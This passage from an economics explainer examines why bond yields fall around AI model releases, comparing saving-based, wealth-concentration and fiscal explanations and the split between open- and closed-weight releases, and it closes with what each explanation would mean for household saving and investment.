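There is little evidence that workers have behaved this way. In the Boston Fed's survey, respondents who worried about losing their jobs to AI were more likely to expect to save less. Andrews and Farboodi find no unusual trading volume in government bonds around model releases, and their data don't identify the buyers.

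The buyers could instead be the rich. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that the owners of capital save more of their income as they get wealthier, because they value wealth for its own sake. AI does work that people used to do, so income moves from workers to these owners, and their extra saving lowers the interest rate. In the long run the rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW)

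where W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value having it. If ρ is 4% and the rate is now 2%, tripling the owners' wealth would lower it to 1%.

In Caballero's model, investors become too optimistic about AI, share prices rise, and companies invest so much in data centres that the interest rate rises for a time. If they build enough before the optimism fades, share prices fall but the economy keeps the equipment and moves to a lower interest rate. If the optimism fades too early, the economy returns to where it began.

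Caballero cites the falls in long-term yields as consistent with the model, since a release could make investors expect a richer economy eventually. But if rates rise during the boom and fall only later, short-term bonds should benefit least from good news. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite among inflation-linked bonds, where yields fell most at the shortest maturities.

Yields could also fall because government debt becomes safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. As people earn more, they move into higher tax brackets, while the cost of Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65. Social Security benefits follow wages until a person claims them and then rise only with prices. By official estimates, if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage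 points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on such programmes.

Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt, after allowing for the rise in interest rates that faster growth would normally bring. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 points, though elsewhere in the same post they say about one point. Around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If yields fall by 0.7 points for every 0.1 points of extra growth, investors would need to have raised their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall. A fall in yields that implies slower growth in the simple model can therefore imply slightly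 faster growth under Kung and colleagues' calculation.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether investors had come to see a US government default as less likely by looking at credit default swaps, which insure against one. The price of this insurance should have fallen if they had, but it showed no clear pattern around releases. The swaps don't cover the risk that the government lets inflation erode its debt, which may be more likely than default. But yields also fell on inflation-linked bonds, which protect their owners from inflation, so a lower risk of inflation probably doesn't fully explain the fall in yields.

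*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the asset manager PIMCO, offers better evidence for the fiscal explanation. It attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to the term premium, the extra return investors demand for locking in a rate for many years. Safer public finances could reduce that premium, but so could households buying long-term bonds for safety.

The fiscal gains also depend on politics. Kung and colleagues note that Congress gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s through tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Job displacement would be a bigger threat, because the government raises much of its revenue by taxing pay and would have to support people who lost their jobs. PIMCO notes that the fiscal argument leaves out this extra spending.

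### Which releases count

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, which means their makers keep the trained model to themselves and sell access to it. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, such as those from Meta or DeepSeek. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, included open-weight models and studied 47 releases, 23 of them open. The table shows how much thirty-year yields changed between fifteen trading days before a release and fifteen trading days after it. The ranges cover different versions of the calculation.

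| Releases | Ordinary government bonds | Inflation-linked bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 closed | Down 0.13 to 0.18 points | Down 0.07 to 0.10 points |
| 23 open | Up 0.11 to 0.15 points | Up 0.07 to 0.09 points |

Yields fall after closed releases and rise after open ones, and the average change across both is close to zero. The rise is less certain than the fall, but the difference between them is statistically clear. AI progress may therefore not lower yields in general, and the simple model's implausibly large totals may come from counting only one kind of release.

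Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care about who gains from it. If many companies can build on a free model, more of them may borrow to invest, which would raise rates. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves, more of the gains may go to wealthy savers, as in Caballero's model. Björkegren offers no firm explanation, and also finds that yields did not consistently depend on whether the Metaculus date moved closer or further away. That finding conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result. When they added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

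Other news can distort any study of this kind. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date, including that one, makes little difference to the result. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and drew their random dates from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions. The falls in long-term bond yields after good news remained significant.

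The releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so a typical day that year is within thirty trading days of about four releases. The study separates their effects by assuming that every release has the same effect and that these effects add up. Few days in 2025 were far enough from any release to serve as a comparison.

Yields began to fall ten to fifteen trading days, or two to three weeks, before the releases. Some people see models early. The evaluator METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Rumours may reach investors sooner than that, but the early fall in yields could also have another cause.

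PIMCO avoids some of this by counting only the release days. It tracked the real rate that markets implied for a five-year period starting five years ahead. On 43 release days since January 2023, that rate fell by a total of about one percentage point, while over the whole period it rose by about one point. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, chance would produce a total change of around 0.4 points over 43 days. The actual fall was more than twice that, although PIMCO reports no formal test and chose its own list of major releases.

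The result also holds in newer data. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study appeared in July 2025 and relied mainly on releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields fell again around the nine good-news releases of 2025, several of which came out after the first version. This makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of dates, but nine releases is a small sample.

Borrowing to build data centres seems to push yields in the opposite direction from model releases. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) point to companies' long-term bonds as one channel in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that technology companies had borrowed $250 billion by early June, and that analysts partly blamed this for the highest thirty-year yields since 2007. MSCI is more doubtful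 in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), because investors have begun to treat many of these companies' bonds as riskier than government debt, so the two compete less directly.

### What a household could conclude

For a family, the reason for the fall in yields matters far more than the fall itself.

| Why yields fell | Wage earner | Owner of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Slightly smaller pay rises | Slightly slower growth in profits |
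| Investors see less chance of extinction or abundance | Slightly more need for ordinary savings | The same |
| Workers save because they expect to lose out (Maresca) | A strong reason to save, though safe savings earn almost nothing | Very high average returns on shares, with high risk |
| The rich save their gains (Caballero) | Higher wages, but a smaller share of output | Losses when share prices correct, then lower returns |
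| Government debt becomes safer (Kung and colleagues) | Pay that probably rises with productivity, and better-funded state benefits | Gains on bonds they already own, unless tax cuts use up the extra revenue |

In the simple model, a household that agrees with the market should hardly change its plans. Equal falls of 0.098 percentage points in r and h cancel out in the rule for planned spending. If growth forecasts fall instead, planned spending grows 0.049 percentage points a year more slowly, or about $30 on an income of $60,000.

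If Maresca's explanation is right, households could need to save much more. In the earlier two-period example, a household with no other support saved 15% of its income when it had even a 5% chance of losing its second wage. Under Caballero's explanation, someone who lives on wages would want to save less. The same household would want to borrow a tenth of its present income if it were sure that its second wage would be 20% higher.

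The explanations also have different implications for what to own. Shares have very high average returns in Maresca's model, while in Caballero's account, investors may be buying them at prices that won't last. So even a household certain that AI releases lower bond yields couldn't tell from that whether to save more or less, or whether to buy shares. Data on who buys bonds around releases would help distinguish the explanations, because Maresca's requires people who live on wages to save more, while Caballero's requires people who are already rich to do so.
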